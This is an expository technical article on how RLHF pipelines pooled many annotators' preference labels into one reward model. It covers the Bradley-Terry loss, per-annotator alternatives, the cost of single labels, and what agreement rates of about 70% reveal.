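# Why RLHF pipelines collapsed annotators into a single reward signal

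## How many people's choices become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. After its initial training, a language model continues text in the style of the text it has read, which is often not what a user wants. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. RLHF turns many of these choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

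Annotators, whom papers also call labelers, raters, contractors or crowdworkers, are paid to judge model outputs. In each comparison, an annotator sees one prompt with two or more responses and picks the best response or ranks them. A second neural network, the reward model, is trained to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward score. From 2017 to 2022, the teams that developed RLHF trained one reward model on the labels of all their annotators together, without using information about who gave each label. This practice is called pooling. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes pooled judgments and a single learned reward as the standard pipeline.

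This section refers repeatedly to five projects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, with annotators from the labeling company Scale AI picking the best of four continuations or summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts and managed their annotators much more closely than the 2019 project had. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 40 contractors to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that carries out written requests. In *Training a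 Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a chat assistant on the choices of crowdworkers who talked with it and picked one of two replies at each turn.

### The pipeline

For InstructGPT, a mature version of this pipeline, Ouyang and colleagues first had annotators write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then sampled four to nine responses to each prompt and asked an annotator to rank them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise choices. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

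The team then built the reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and trained the network on the rankings.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers prompts from OpenAI's customers, and the reward model scores the answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the imitation-trained model, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. Annotators label nothing during this step. The reward model's scores take the place of all forty annotators' judgments, so differences between annotators that the scores don't capture cannot guide the policy.

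A team can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week.

### The loss, without and with the annotator

To get from choices to scores, all five projects relied on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, or on a close relative of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from its original form: each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives the version that RLHF uses:

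$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero.

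Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for InstructGPT:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score computed by the reward model with parameters $\theta$. In each pair, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one (the loser). $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $E$ is an average over it, and $N=\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs in the ranking. A pair's loss is about 0.05 when the winner scores 3 points higher than the loser, and about 3.05 when the loser scores 3 points higher. Training therefore changes scores mostly where the model scores the loser well above the winner.

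Ziegler and colleagues used the four-way version, which compares the chosen response with the other three at once. With two options, this version reduces to the formula above.

Each record in $D$ is a triple of prompt, winner and loser, and no symbol in the loss refers to the person who chose, so different people's choices are pooled. Annotators were left out from the start. Christiano and colleagues stored triples of two clips and a preference, and referred throughout to "the human", although several contractors could label the same training run.

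Putting the annotator back takes one more symbol. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model the probability that a particular rater $h$ prefers one response to another. In InstructGPT's notation, their change gives:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\,E_{(h,\,x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w,h)-r_\theta(x,y_l,h)\big)\Big]$$

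Each record now has a fourth entry, $h$, which identifies the person who gave the label, and the score may depend on it. This entry can be an arbitrary number that reveals nothing else about the person. Barreto and colleagues say this is not a strong requirement, since someone had to give the label. They say leaving out $h$ amounts to assuming a single user who holds the average preference.

The way $h$ enters the score determines whether the model can represent people with different rankings. In Barreto and colleagues' design, the network learns features common to everyone, and each person has their own weights on them, so two people can rank the same responses in opposite orders. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) makes a smaller correction, keeping one shared score $r$ and giving each rater a slope and an offset, $\alpha_h r + \beta_h$. This suits ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, where some people bunch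 their marks together and others spread them out. In a pairwise choice, the offset cancels and a positive slope changes only how decisive a rater looks, so the model still has one ranking for everybody despite its annotator index.

Barreto and colleagues show that if all users share the same preferences, a model that uses the index to tell them apart is no more accurate than one that doesn't, and generally needs more examples to match its accuracy.

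### Six places where annotators merge

The loss is not the only place where several people become one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts the designers' decisions into selecting annotators, instructing them, validating their labels and aggregating the results. Following individual people through the pipeline calls for a slightly finer division:

1. whom the team hires and keeps
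2. what instructions annotators receive
3. how many annotators judge each comparison
4. whether the records keep their identities
5. whether the loss uses those identities
6. whether training produces one policy for everyone

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied cases on which annotators disagreed. In one case, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word discussion of the factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that leaves the choice to personal preference. The paper lists this case under disagreements about verbosity. Suppose two annotators, Ruth and Tomas, apply to work on InstructGPT, and Ruth prefers the long answer while Tomas prefers the short one.

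Ruth and Tomas may not both be hired. OpenAI's researchers ranked some model outputs themselves and checked how often each applicant agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The other three hiring criteria concerned sensitive material. If the researchers prefer short answers, Ruth will disagree with them whenever length decides the ranking. Enough disagreements would keep her out, and the data would then include none of her preferences. Stiennon and colleagues applied a similar threshold for speed and agreement, and later fired the lowest performers. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues reviewed the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the early data. They judged these workers mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations, so a preference about length would not have counted against Ruth or Tomas.

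If both annotators pass, the instructions can make their labels agree even though their tastes differ. InstructGPT's guidelines for its final evaluations list "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" among the marks of a helpful response. Ruth may decide that a 356-word answer about a necklace is too long by this standard and mark the short answer as better, though she would rather have received the long one. If she is unsure, she can ask the researchers in a shared chat room, and their reply may settle the point for every annotator who reads it. At Anthropic, crowdworkers largely used their own sense of what was helpful, so the two would more likely have recorded what they actually liked.

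If labelers still disagree after following the guidelines, the dataset usually won't show it, because most InstructGPT comparisons went to a single contractor. Either Ruth or Tomas gets the necklace question, so chance determines whose preferred answer is recorded as the winner. Earlier projects did have some overlap. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different labelers, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. When a question has several labels, a team can keep each one as a separate record or reduce them to a majority vote, which removes the minority's answer before any reward model is trained.

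If the necklace question falls in such an overlap and the team keeps both labels without recording who gave them, the two records look the same as one person changing their mind. The interface that Ziegler and colleagues used returned only the number of the chosen option. In later projects, OpenAI could tell its annotators apart. Stiennon and colleagues built a website on which each labeler had a profile, and Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups to test whether a reward model trained on four groups could predict the fifth group's choices.

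Recording who made each choice doesn't affect the reward model if the loss doesn't use that information. Let $d$ be the score of the long answer minus the score of the short one. Ruth chose the long answer, so her record adds $-\log\sigma(d)$ to the loss. Tomas chose the short one, so his adds $-\log\sigma(-d)$. Considering only these two records, the total loss is smallest at $d=0$, a tie that describes neither person's preference. If the score also depends on the annotator, each person has a separate $d$. Ruth's can be large and positive and Tomas's large and negative, which brings the loss on both records close to zero.

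A reward model that gives Ruth and Tomas separate scores still doesn't settle which reward to train the policy on. The InstructGPT policy receives a prompt with no information about who will read the answer, and PPO needs one number for each response. Developers have to average the two scores, pick one, or build a policy that takes the reader into account. Barreto and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a response and a randomly drawn user then rewards it or doesn't. A player who must choose before learning who the user is can please only one of Ruth and Tomas, while a player who chooses afterwards can please whichever one is drawn.

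Some of these mergers are easier to undo than others. A team that recorded which annotator made each choice can refit the reward model with an annotator index years later, using the same data. But it cannot recover the preferences of applicants it rejected or second opinions it never collected. Explaining only the loss function would therefore miss much of the pooling, some of which happened before there was any data to fit.

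### Sorting the reasons

Two distinctions help in judging teams' reasons for pooling annotators' choices. The first is between principled and incidental reasons. A principled reason would still favor pooling, given the pipeline's purpose, even if labels were free and records complete. An incidental reason depends on budget, tooling, deadlines or inherited habit. If all forty contractors had judged the necklace at no cost, with a name attached to each label, any reason the team still had for fitting one score would be principled.

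Whether a reason for pooling annotators is principled depends partly on the pipeline's purpose. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers' own. An annotator with different taste falls short of that standard, and a larger budget would not change this. Bai and colleagues did not prescribe what "helpful" means and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, so they could not defend pooling in the same way, though they might have had another principled defense. Pooling for an incidental reason can still be sensible for a team with a fixed budget, and pooling for a principled reason can be unwise if the pipeline's aim is poor.

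The other distinction is whether a team gave its reason at the time or someone else inferred it later. Ouyang and colleagues stated theirs directly when they wrote that most comparisons got one label "for cost reasons". *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) makes a later inference. It argues that ordinary reward modeling implicitly assumes uniform preferences across users, even though the system often has annotators' identifiers available. The mathematics is sound, but it shows what would have to be true for the pooled model to fit everyone, not what anybody at OpenAI believed. In fact, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their labelers disagreed on many examples, and that in those cases the average labeler's preference might be the wrong target.

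Readers often have to infer why a team made its design choices. Coyne finds the published justifications "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated", and according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), teams sometimes adjust preference data for differences between labelers but don't always document it. If a paper never mentions annotator identity, the team may have deliberately left it out, or may equally have reused the previous project's loss function without ever discussing the question.

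## One label per comparison, for cost and throughput

Before RLHF, projects that paid crowdworkers to label data usually bought several labels for each item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, put the typical number at three or five. For example, several workers might say whether the object in a picture is a pedestrian, and the platform would keep the majority answer. *Minority Reports* (2025) still describes this workflow.

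The RLHF teams mostly collected one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they usually did so "in order to maximize label throughput", just after noting that combining several people's labels would give more reliable data. Ouyang and colleagues gave cost as their reason and listed the practice among their method's limitations. They said that multiple labels could help find the comparisons on which contractors disagree, where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

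Stiennon and colleagues paid their labelers by the hour, so throughput and cost were nearly the same thing. The labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, then compared the two summaries. The training data took thousands of hours for about 65,000 comparisons, or roughly two minutes or more of paid time each. Comparisons took longer on harder material. In *WebGPT*, a 2021 OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues reported about 10 minutes per comparison, which comes to some 3,600 hours for their 21,500 comparisons. A second annotator would have had to read the same question, answers and sources, so a repeated label would have cost about as much as a new one.

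Ouyang and colleagues gave a separate reason for keeping their team to about 40 contractors. A small group working full-time made "high-bandwidth communication" easier. The small team also made second labels scarcer, because it could produce only a limited number of labels per week. Labeling everything twice would have taken either twice as long or twice as many people to train and advise.

### Thirty-six pairs from one person

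Ouyang and colleagues' rankings produced more comparisons for each annotator's time than Stiennon and colleagues' choices between two summaries. An annotator who read and ranked nine responses produced 36 comparisons, which would have required reading 72 responses if each pair were judged separately. Across the training set, the rankings supplied somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgments, because the eight pairs of neighbors determine the other 28. If the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third.

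Because of this redundancy, the reward model overfit in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It fitted the training data too closely and predicted new choices worse. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train on it eight times. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together, which also meant the reward model had to score each response only once.

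All 36 pairs also reflect one person's taste. If Ruth ranks nine answers about the necklace from longest to shortest, every pair records the longer answer as the winner. Tomas would have picked the shorter answer in every pair, but he isn't asked to rank them. Ranking increased the number of pairs per prompt by a factor of up to 36, but they still came from one person.

### The chat interface

In Bai and colleagues' setup at Anthropic, the interface could not accommodate a second annotator during a conversation, because each conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker had just picked. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons. If Ruth asks about the necklace and picks the long reply, her next message responds to that reply. Tomas would have picked the short one, but the conversation does not continue from it. Four choices between two replies allow 16 paths, and each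 conversation follows only one.

People could still add labels afterwards. Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves to see how often they agreed with the crowdworkers. But a later judge is assessing the reply to somebody else's question, so Tomas has to guess why Ruth asked about the necklace. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem with most of their data, because customers had written about 80% of the prompts behind the rankings. They acknowledged that a labeler might misread what the customer wanted.

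When the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the reply, they may favor replies that agree with them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises this as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman. It also explains that separating the two roles is hard because a conversation with several turns has to continue in real time and cannot wait for someone else to choose.

Bai and colleagues also had an economic argument for checking labels lightly. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would bring "comparable RoI" (return on investment) to that of a smaller dataset with more validation and filtering. They ended up with about 162,000 comparisons. Roughly 80% of their data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they paid workers by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

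### New comparisons or repeated ones

All three teams were betting that a label on a new comparison teaches a model more than another label on an old one. A simplified example shows why this is usually a good bet. Suppose a reward model needs to learn how much annotators value brevity. Each comparison gives a rough estimate, which can be off for two reasons. The prompt and responses may be unusual, which adds a variance of $\sigma_c^2$, and the person's judgment may be off, which adds a variance of $\sigma_j^2$. A team that can afford $B$ labels and puts $m$ of them on each comparison covers $B/m$ comparisons. If the errors are independent, the variance of its average estimate is:

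$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_j^2/m}{B/m}=\frac{m\,\sigma_c^2+\sigma_j^2}{B}$$

The part due to errors of judgment, $\sigma_j^2/B$, is the same for every $m$, because these errors average out as well across comparisons as within one. The part due to unusual comparisons grows with $m$, because the team sees fewer comparisons. If the two variances are equal, buying three labels per comparison instead of one doubles the variance of the estimate.

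Khetan and colleagues proved a related result for image classifiers. In their model, each picture has a true label, and each worker has a fixed probability of confusing one category with another. Given a fixed number of labels, labeling many pictures once works better for their training method than labeling fewer pictures several times, provided that the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Their experiments, which included real crowdworkers' labels, supported the same policy when new pictures cost almost nothing. *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) also notes that repeated labels can reduce the error from label noise, but that the same money could buy labels on more distinct items.

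RLHF easily meets the condition that new items cost little. Stiennon and colleagues had over 120,000 Reddit posts after filtering, and they could use their models to generate as many summaries of each post as they wanted.

The teams also measured how much more data improved reward model accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Nakano and colleagues found a gain of about 1.8 points per doubling. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling.

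These figures give a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by labeling fewer comparisons more than once. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers a budget of 12,000 annotations, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. With the same number of labels, Stiennon and colleagues could have replaced their 65,000 comparisons with about 21,600 labeled three times each. Cutting the comparisons to a third removes about 1.6 doublings of the data, which would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points at their rate and 2.9 at Nakano and colleagues' rate. Repeated labeling would be worthwhile only if the cleaner labels raised accuracy by more than that.

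Stiennon and colleagues' attempts to clean their data suggest that this would have been difficult. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the others did not help either. This evidence is indirect because filtering discards labels the team has already paid for, whereas a majority vote uses them.

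Labeling each example only once can be the wrong choice when new examples stop helping. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared single and repeated labels on a limited budget, for a task in which annotators draw boxes around objects. On one dataset, accuracy soon leveled off as the number of examples grew, so repeating labels instead of adding examples sacrificed little. Even there, repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that modeled the annotators separately.

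That finding suggests that pooling itself gave teams less reason to buy a second label for each comparison. Opposite answers from Ruth and Tomas only pull a pooled reward model toward a tie, while a per-annotator model could learn something about each of them.

The statistical argument also depends on what the labels are meant to estimate. Khetan and colleagues' proof assumes that every item has one correct label and that any other label is an error. The necklace question may have no single correct label. Collecting one label per comparison can still be efficient if the team wants to estimate the average preference of its annotators. Stable differences between annotators then add to $\sigma_j^2$ in the formula above, as long as the team assigns comparisons at random. However, more labels from the same 40 people cannot correct for how those 40 differ from everyone else.

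*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes dividing a fixed labeling budget unevenly, giving some examples many labels and others one or none. If Ouyang and colleagues had collected three rankings for 5% of their prompts and one for the rest, they would have needed only 10% more rankings. The OpenAI teams had more than one annotator label some comparisons, which let them report agreement rates. Cost is a good explanation for why teams didn't repeat every label, but it only weakly explains why they didn't study disagreement on a sample.

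### What three labels bought

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the benefit of extra labels. On comparisons that enough people had judged, a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time. Using three labelers and taking their most common choice raised this to 77%.

Three independent judges should have done better. If each labeler matches the researchers with probability 0.72, regardless of what the others choose, a majority matches when all three do or when exactly two do:

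$$0.72^3+3(0.72^2)(0.28)\approx 0.37+0.44=0.81$$

The vote should have gained nine points, almost twice what it did.

Much of the shortfall could come from the researchers, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each researcher finds it with probability $q$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $q^2+(1-q)^2=0.73$, which gives $q\approx 0.84$. Even a labeler who never made a mistake would then match a researcher only 84% of the time.

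Under the same assumptions, a labeler who matches a researcher 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time, because some of the mismatches are the researcher's errors. A majority of three such labelers is right about 92% of the time and matches the researcher about 78% of the time. Allowing for the researchers' inconsistency lowers the prediction from 81% to 78%, within a point of the actual result. The fit is less exact than it looks, because the 73% has a margin of error of four points either way and comes from a different subset of comparisons.

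Differences in difficulty could also explain the gap. If labelers matched the researchers 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 54% of the time on the other half, their average would be 72%. A majority vote of three labelers would raise the easy half to 97% but the hard half only to 56%, for an average of 77%. Difficulty did vary in practice, with researchers agreeing with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest.

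A third possibility is that labelers share a preference that the researchers lack. A vote then makes the labelers' preference clearer without bringing it closer to the researchers'. One comparison in the dataset shows how such a preference might arise. It pairs two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first covers more of the situation but includes a doubt the poster never expresses, while the second is accurate but misses the gist. Four of the seven labelers who judged the pair chose the first. Of the 35 possible panels of three drawn from those seven, 22 would choose the first summary and 13 the second. Voting would reduce a question about how to weigh coverage against accuracy to a single winner, which would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

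These explanations can all be partly true, and the two agreement figures are not enough to distinguish them. But they have different implications for spending. Extra votes help with individual slips but do little about shared preferences or a standard that even the researchers apply inconsistently. Discussion may work better in those cases. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. A small team in close contact may therefore partly substitute for repeated labels, because an answer in the shared chat room can settle a point for everyone, beyond the single comparison that a vote would settle.

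### What the teams could afford

OpenAI could probably have paid for second labels, judging by the figures of Ouyang and colleagues, who gave "cost reasons" for using one. They measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of running at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of these units. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, and the imitation stage before it took 4.9, together less than 2% of the GPT-3 figure. They also reported that the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, had cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. They argued that spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models.

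More plausibly, a second label was worth less than a label on a new prompt. A research team's budget is separate from the company's, though, and Stiennon and colleagues seem to have been more constrained by theirs in 2020. They wanted to compare their method with a model trained on human-written summaries that had taken the same amount of labeler time, but dropped the plan as "prohibitively expensive". Labeling every comparison a second time would have cost a similar amount.

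Human preference data is still expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the market as of 2026, puts the cost of making the most of it at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about \$500,000, and a typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Teams can expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. At this price, collecting three labels per comparison would either raise the cost to \$1.5 million or cut the number of comparisons to a third.

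The book gives contract totals but no price per comparison, which can be roughly estimated from the annotation times. At an assumed wage of \$30 an hour, a two-minute choice between summaries costs \$1 in labor and a ten-minute comparison of sourced answers costs \$5, before the vendor's overhead and profit. At \$5 each, \$500,000 would buy 100,000 comparisons. Specialists in mathematics or programming would presumably cost more.

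Time can limit labeling even when a company has plenty of money. The book reports that vendors have a limited supply of workers and that customers must book high-demand subjects weeks ahead. It also says that preference data works best when the responses come from the current family of models, so a team that waits for second labels risks collecting them on responses its newer models would no longer give. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week, so they would have faced this problem with any slow system of repeated labels.

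### Why cost does not explain pooling

Despite these expenses, a team can still record who gave each label. One byte can distinguish 256 people, so identifiers for all 65,000 of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons would fit in about 65 kilobytes. OpenAI already had this information for its later projects. Cost explains why only one of Ruth and Tomas judged the necklace question, but not why a team would discard the record of which one did.

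A per-annotator model also doesn't require several people to judge the same comparison. Khetan and colleagues showed how to estimate each worker's quality when every item has only one label. Dawid and Skene's standard 1979 method relies on workers labeling the same items, and with one label per item it rates every worker as perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead train a classifier on everyone's labels and check how often each worker agrees with its predictions, since careful workers agree more often than those who answer at random. They then give more weight to labels from reliable workers, retrain the classifier and repeat the process. The method needs only worker identifiers and enough labels from each person.

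The records Khetan and colleagues used to find annotators' mistakes could also be used to find their preferences. If Ruth departs from a pooled reward model mainly when one answer is much longer than the other, her preference for length will show up across hundreds of prompts that Tomas never saw. InstructGPT's contractors gave enough labels to attempt this, since 33,000 rankings divided evenly among 40 people would be more than 800 each.

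A limited budget can be a reason to pool labels. Eight hundred rankings are far too few to train a separate reward model as good as one trained on all 33,000. Barreto and colleagues showed that even a model that shares most of its parameters between people generally needs more data than a pooled one if everyone wants the same thing. A team that believed its annotators wanted the same things could reasonably have pooled their labels to save data. But the two OpenAI teams gave cost and throughput as reasons for how many labels to buy for each comparison, not for pooling them. A team would also have to believe that the disagreement between its annotators was mostly noise to justify ignoring who gave each label.

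## What an agreement rate of about seventy percent shows

To find out whether disagreement was mostly noise, teams first had to measure it. They published the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. When people chose between two responses, the rate was usually a little above 70%. Ouyang and colleagues called their rates "quite high", while Bai and colleagues found 63% and called it poor.

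An agreement rate of about seventy percent can occur when annotators want the same thing but sometimes make mistakes, or when they want different things. If they only make mistakes, pooling their labels averages the mistakes out. But if one annotator in six wants the opposite of what the others want, pooling trains the model to give that person the answer they would have rejected.

### Who agreed with whom

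The published rates compare different kinds of people, and some involve four options instead of two.

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happiest story continuation | two labelers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | an author and a labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | two authors | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best summary | two labelers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
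| | an author and a labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | two authors | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better summary | two labelers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| | a labeler and a researcher | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| | two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | two screened labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| | two unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, chat assistant | a researcher and a crowdworker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

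The 2019 figures come from an appendix, for which two of the authors answered 100 questions that five labelers had already answered. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix, which reports all three kinds of pair with margins of error, gives them as the agreement between two labelers.

The last column puts the two-option and four-option rates on one scale:

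$$\text{corrected agreement}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

Correcting for chance gives people who choose at random a score of 0 and people who always agree a score of 1. Two people who pick at random between two responses agree half the time, so a rate of 73% becomes $(0.73-0.5)/0.5=0.46$, a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. Ziegler and his coauthors agreed with each other 62% of the time, but they chose among four options, so their corrected score is slightly higher than 0.46. Their labelers did much worse than those of the later OpenAI projects.

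Even corrected scores are only roughly comparable across formats. Suppose people agree that two of four summaries are good and two are bad, and have no preference within either pair. Two people asked to pick the best of the four will agree half the time, for a corrected score of 0.33. If they compare every possible pair instead, they will agree on all four pairs that match a good summary with a bad one and, on average, on one of the other two. Their agreement rises to 83% and their corrected score to 0.67, though their preferences haven't changed.

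The rates also depend on which comparisons count. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest preference the interface offered. Both rules remove close calls, which should raise agreement, so the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported probably overstates agreement across all comparisons. However, that figure comes from about 320 comparisons that they suspected were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

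In the InstructGPT figures, the agreement rate among screened labelers was almost five percentage points lower than among unscreened ones, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each figure. If the screening test had selected people with similar tastes, the screened labelers should have agreed with each other more. The two groups may have judged different material, but there is no sign in the figures that screening produced an unusually uniform team.

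### Three groups that agree 73% of the time

Three imaginary groups of annotators show how little the rate reveals about its cause.

If everyone in a group prefers the same response in each comparison, but each person makes mistakes and picks it only 84% of the time, two members will agree about 73% of the time. This is the same calculation as for Stiennon's researchers in the previous section.

In a hypothetical group whose members flip a coin when they have no preference, everyone picks the same winner in 46% of comparisons. Nobody has a preference in the other 54%, so any two members agree on those half the time. The overall agreement rate is $0.46+0.54\times 0.5=0.73$.

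In a hypothetical group, 84% of people rank all possible responses the same way, the other 16% rank them in exactly the reverse order, and nobody makes mistakes when comparing them. Two people chosen at random agree only when they share a ranking, which happens with probability $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx 0.73$.

If each comparison has one label and no annotator ID, the data from a group that shares a preference but sometimes slips would be statistically identical to the data from a group split into two camps. In both, 84% of labels favor one response, and a pooled reward model would learn to score it about 1.7 points above the other. A policy that always gives the higher-scoring response would satisfy everyone in the first group, but 16% of people in the second would always get the response they like less.

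How accurate a reward model can become also depends on why labelers disagree, and in some cases a model can exceed the rate at which they agree. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had trained on, almost exactly the rate at which screened labelers matched each other. If the labelers were choosing at random on half of the comparisons, no model could beat their agreement rate. But if they shared the same preferences and sometimes chose the other response by mistake, a perfect model would reach 84%, because it would always predict the response that people pick 84% of the time. If they formed two camps with different preferences, a model trained on their pooled choices could also reach 84%, and a model that predicted each annotator separately could reach 100%.

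### Asking the same person again

Other measurements would tell the three groups apart:

| Measurement | Slips | Coin flips | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people judge the same comparison | agree 73% of the time | agree 73% of the time | agree 73% of the time |
| One person judges the same comparison twice | same answer 73% of the time | same answer 73% of the time | always the same answer |
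| Many people judge one comparison | always split 84 to 16 | unanimous, or split evenly | always split 84 to 16 |
| One person's choices are checked against the majority over many comparisons | everyone matches 84% of the time | everyone matches about 73% of the time | 84% of people always match, 16% never do |

Asking annotators to judge the same comparison twice, once they have forgotten their first answer, shows whether they disagree because they have different stable preferences. If they do, they will agree with themselves more often than with each other. Repeat labels can't separate occasional mistakes from random choices between near-equal responses, since both make people as inconsistent with themselves as with each other. To tell these apart, a team needs many labels on each comparison, to see whether a few comparisons account for most of the disagreement.

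Real annotators are likely to be a mixture, and repeated questions can measure the proportions. For a given comparison, let $p$ be the probability that a particular person picks the first response, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ over all annotators. Two different people disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and one person asked twice gives different answers with average probability $2E[p(1-p)]$. The two are related by:

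$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)=2\,E[p(1-p)]+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The variance of $p$ is zero if everyone has the same inclination and grows as their inclinations differ more. A team can therefore subtract the rate at which one person contradicts themselves from the rate at which two people disagree. If those rates are 15% and 27%, the remaining 12 points come from stable differences between people.

Following one person across many comparisons costs less because no question has to be repeated, but it finds only differences that form a pattern, such as Ruth's preference for long answers. Suppose instead that Ruth prefers gold necklaces to silver ones, Tomas prefers one style of hot pot to another, and neither taste predicts anything else. Each would be in the minority on a few unrelated comparisons, and only asking them again would show that those choices weren't accidents.

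Neither method shows why a person is consistent. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers if asked again, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement between them.

None of the rates in the first table comes from asking one person twice.

### What the teams' own figures suggest

Some of the disagreement must come from close calls. Researchers working with Stiennon agreed less on hard comparisons than on easy ones. Labelers also rated their confidence in each judgment on a nine-point scale, and the team could set a confidence threshold for each labeler above which the labels should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Neither pattern would appear if labelers made mistakes at the same rate on every comparison, or if they were split into two perfectly opposed camps.

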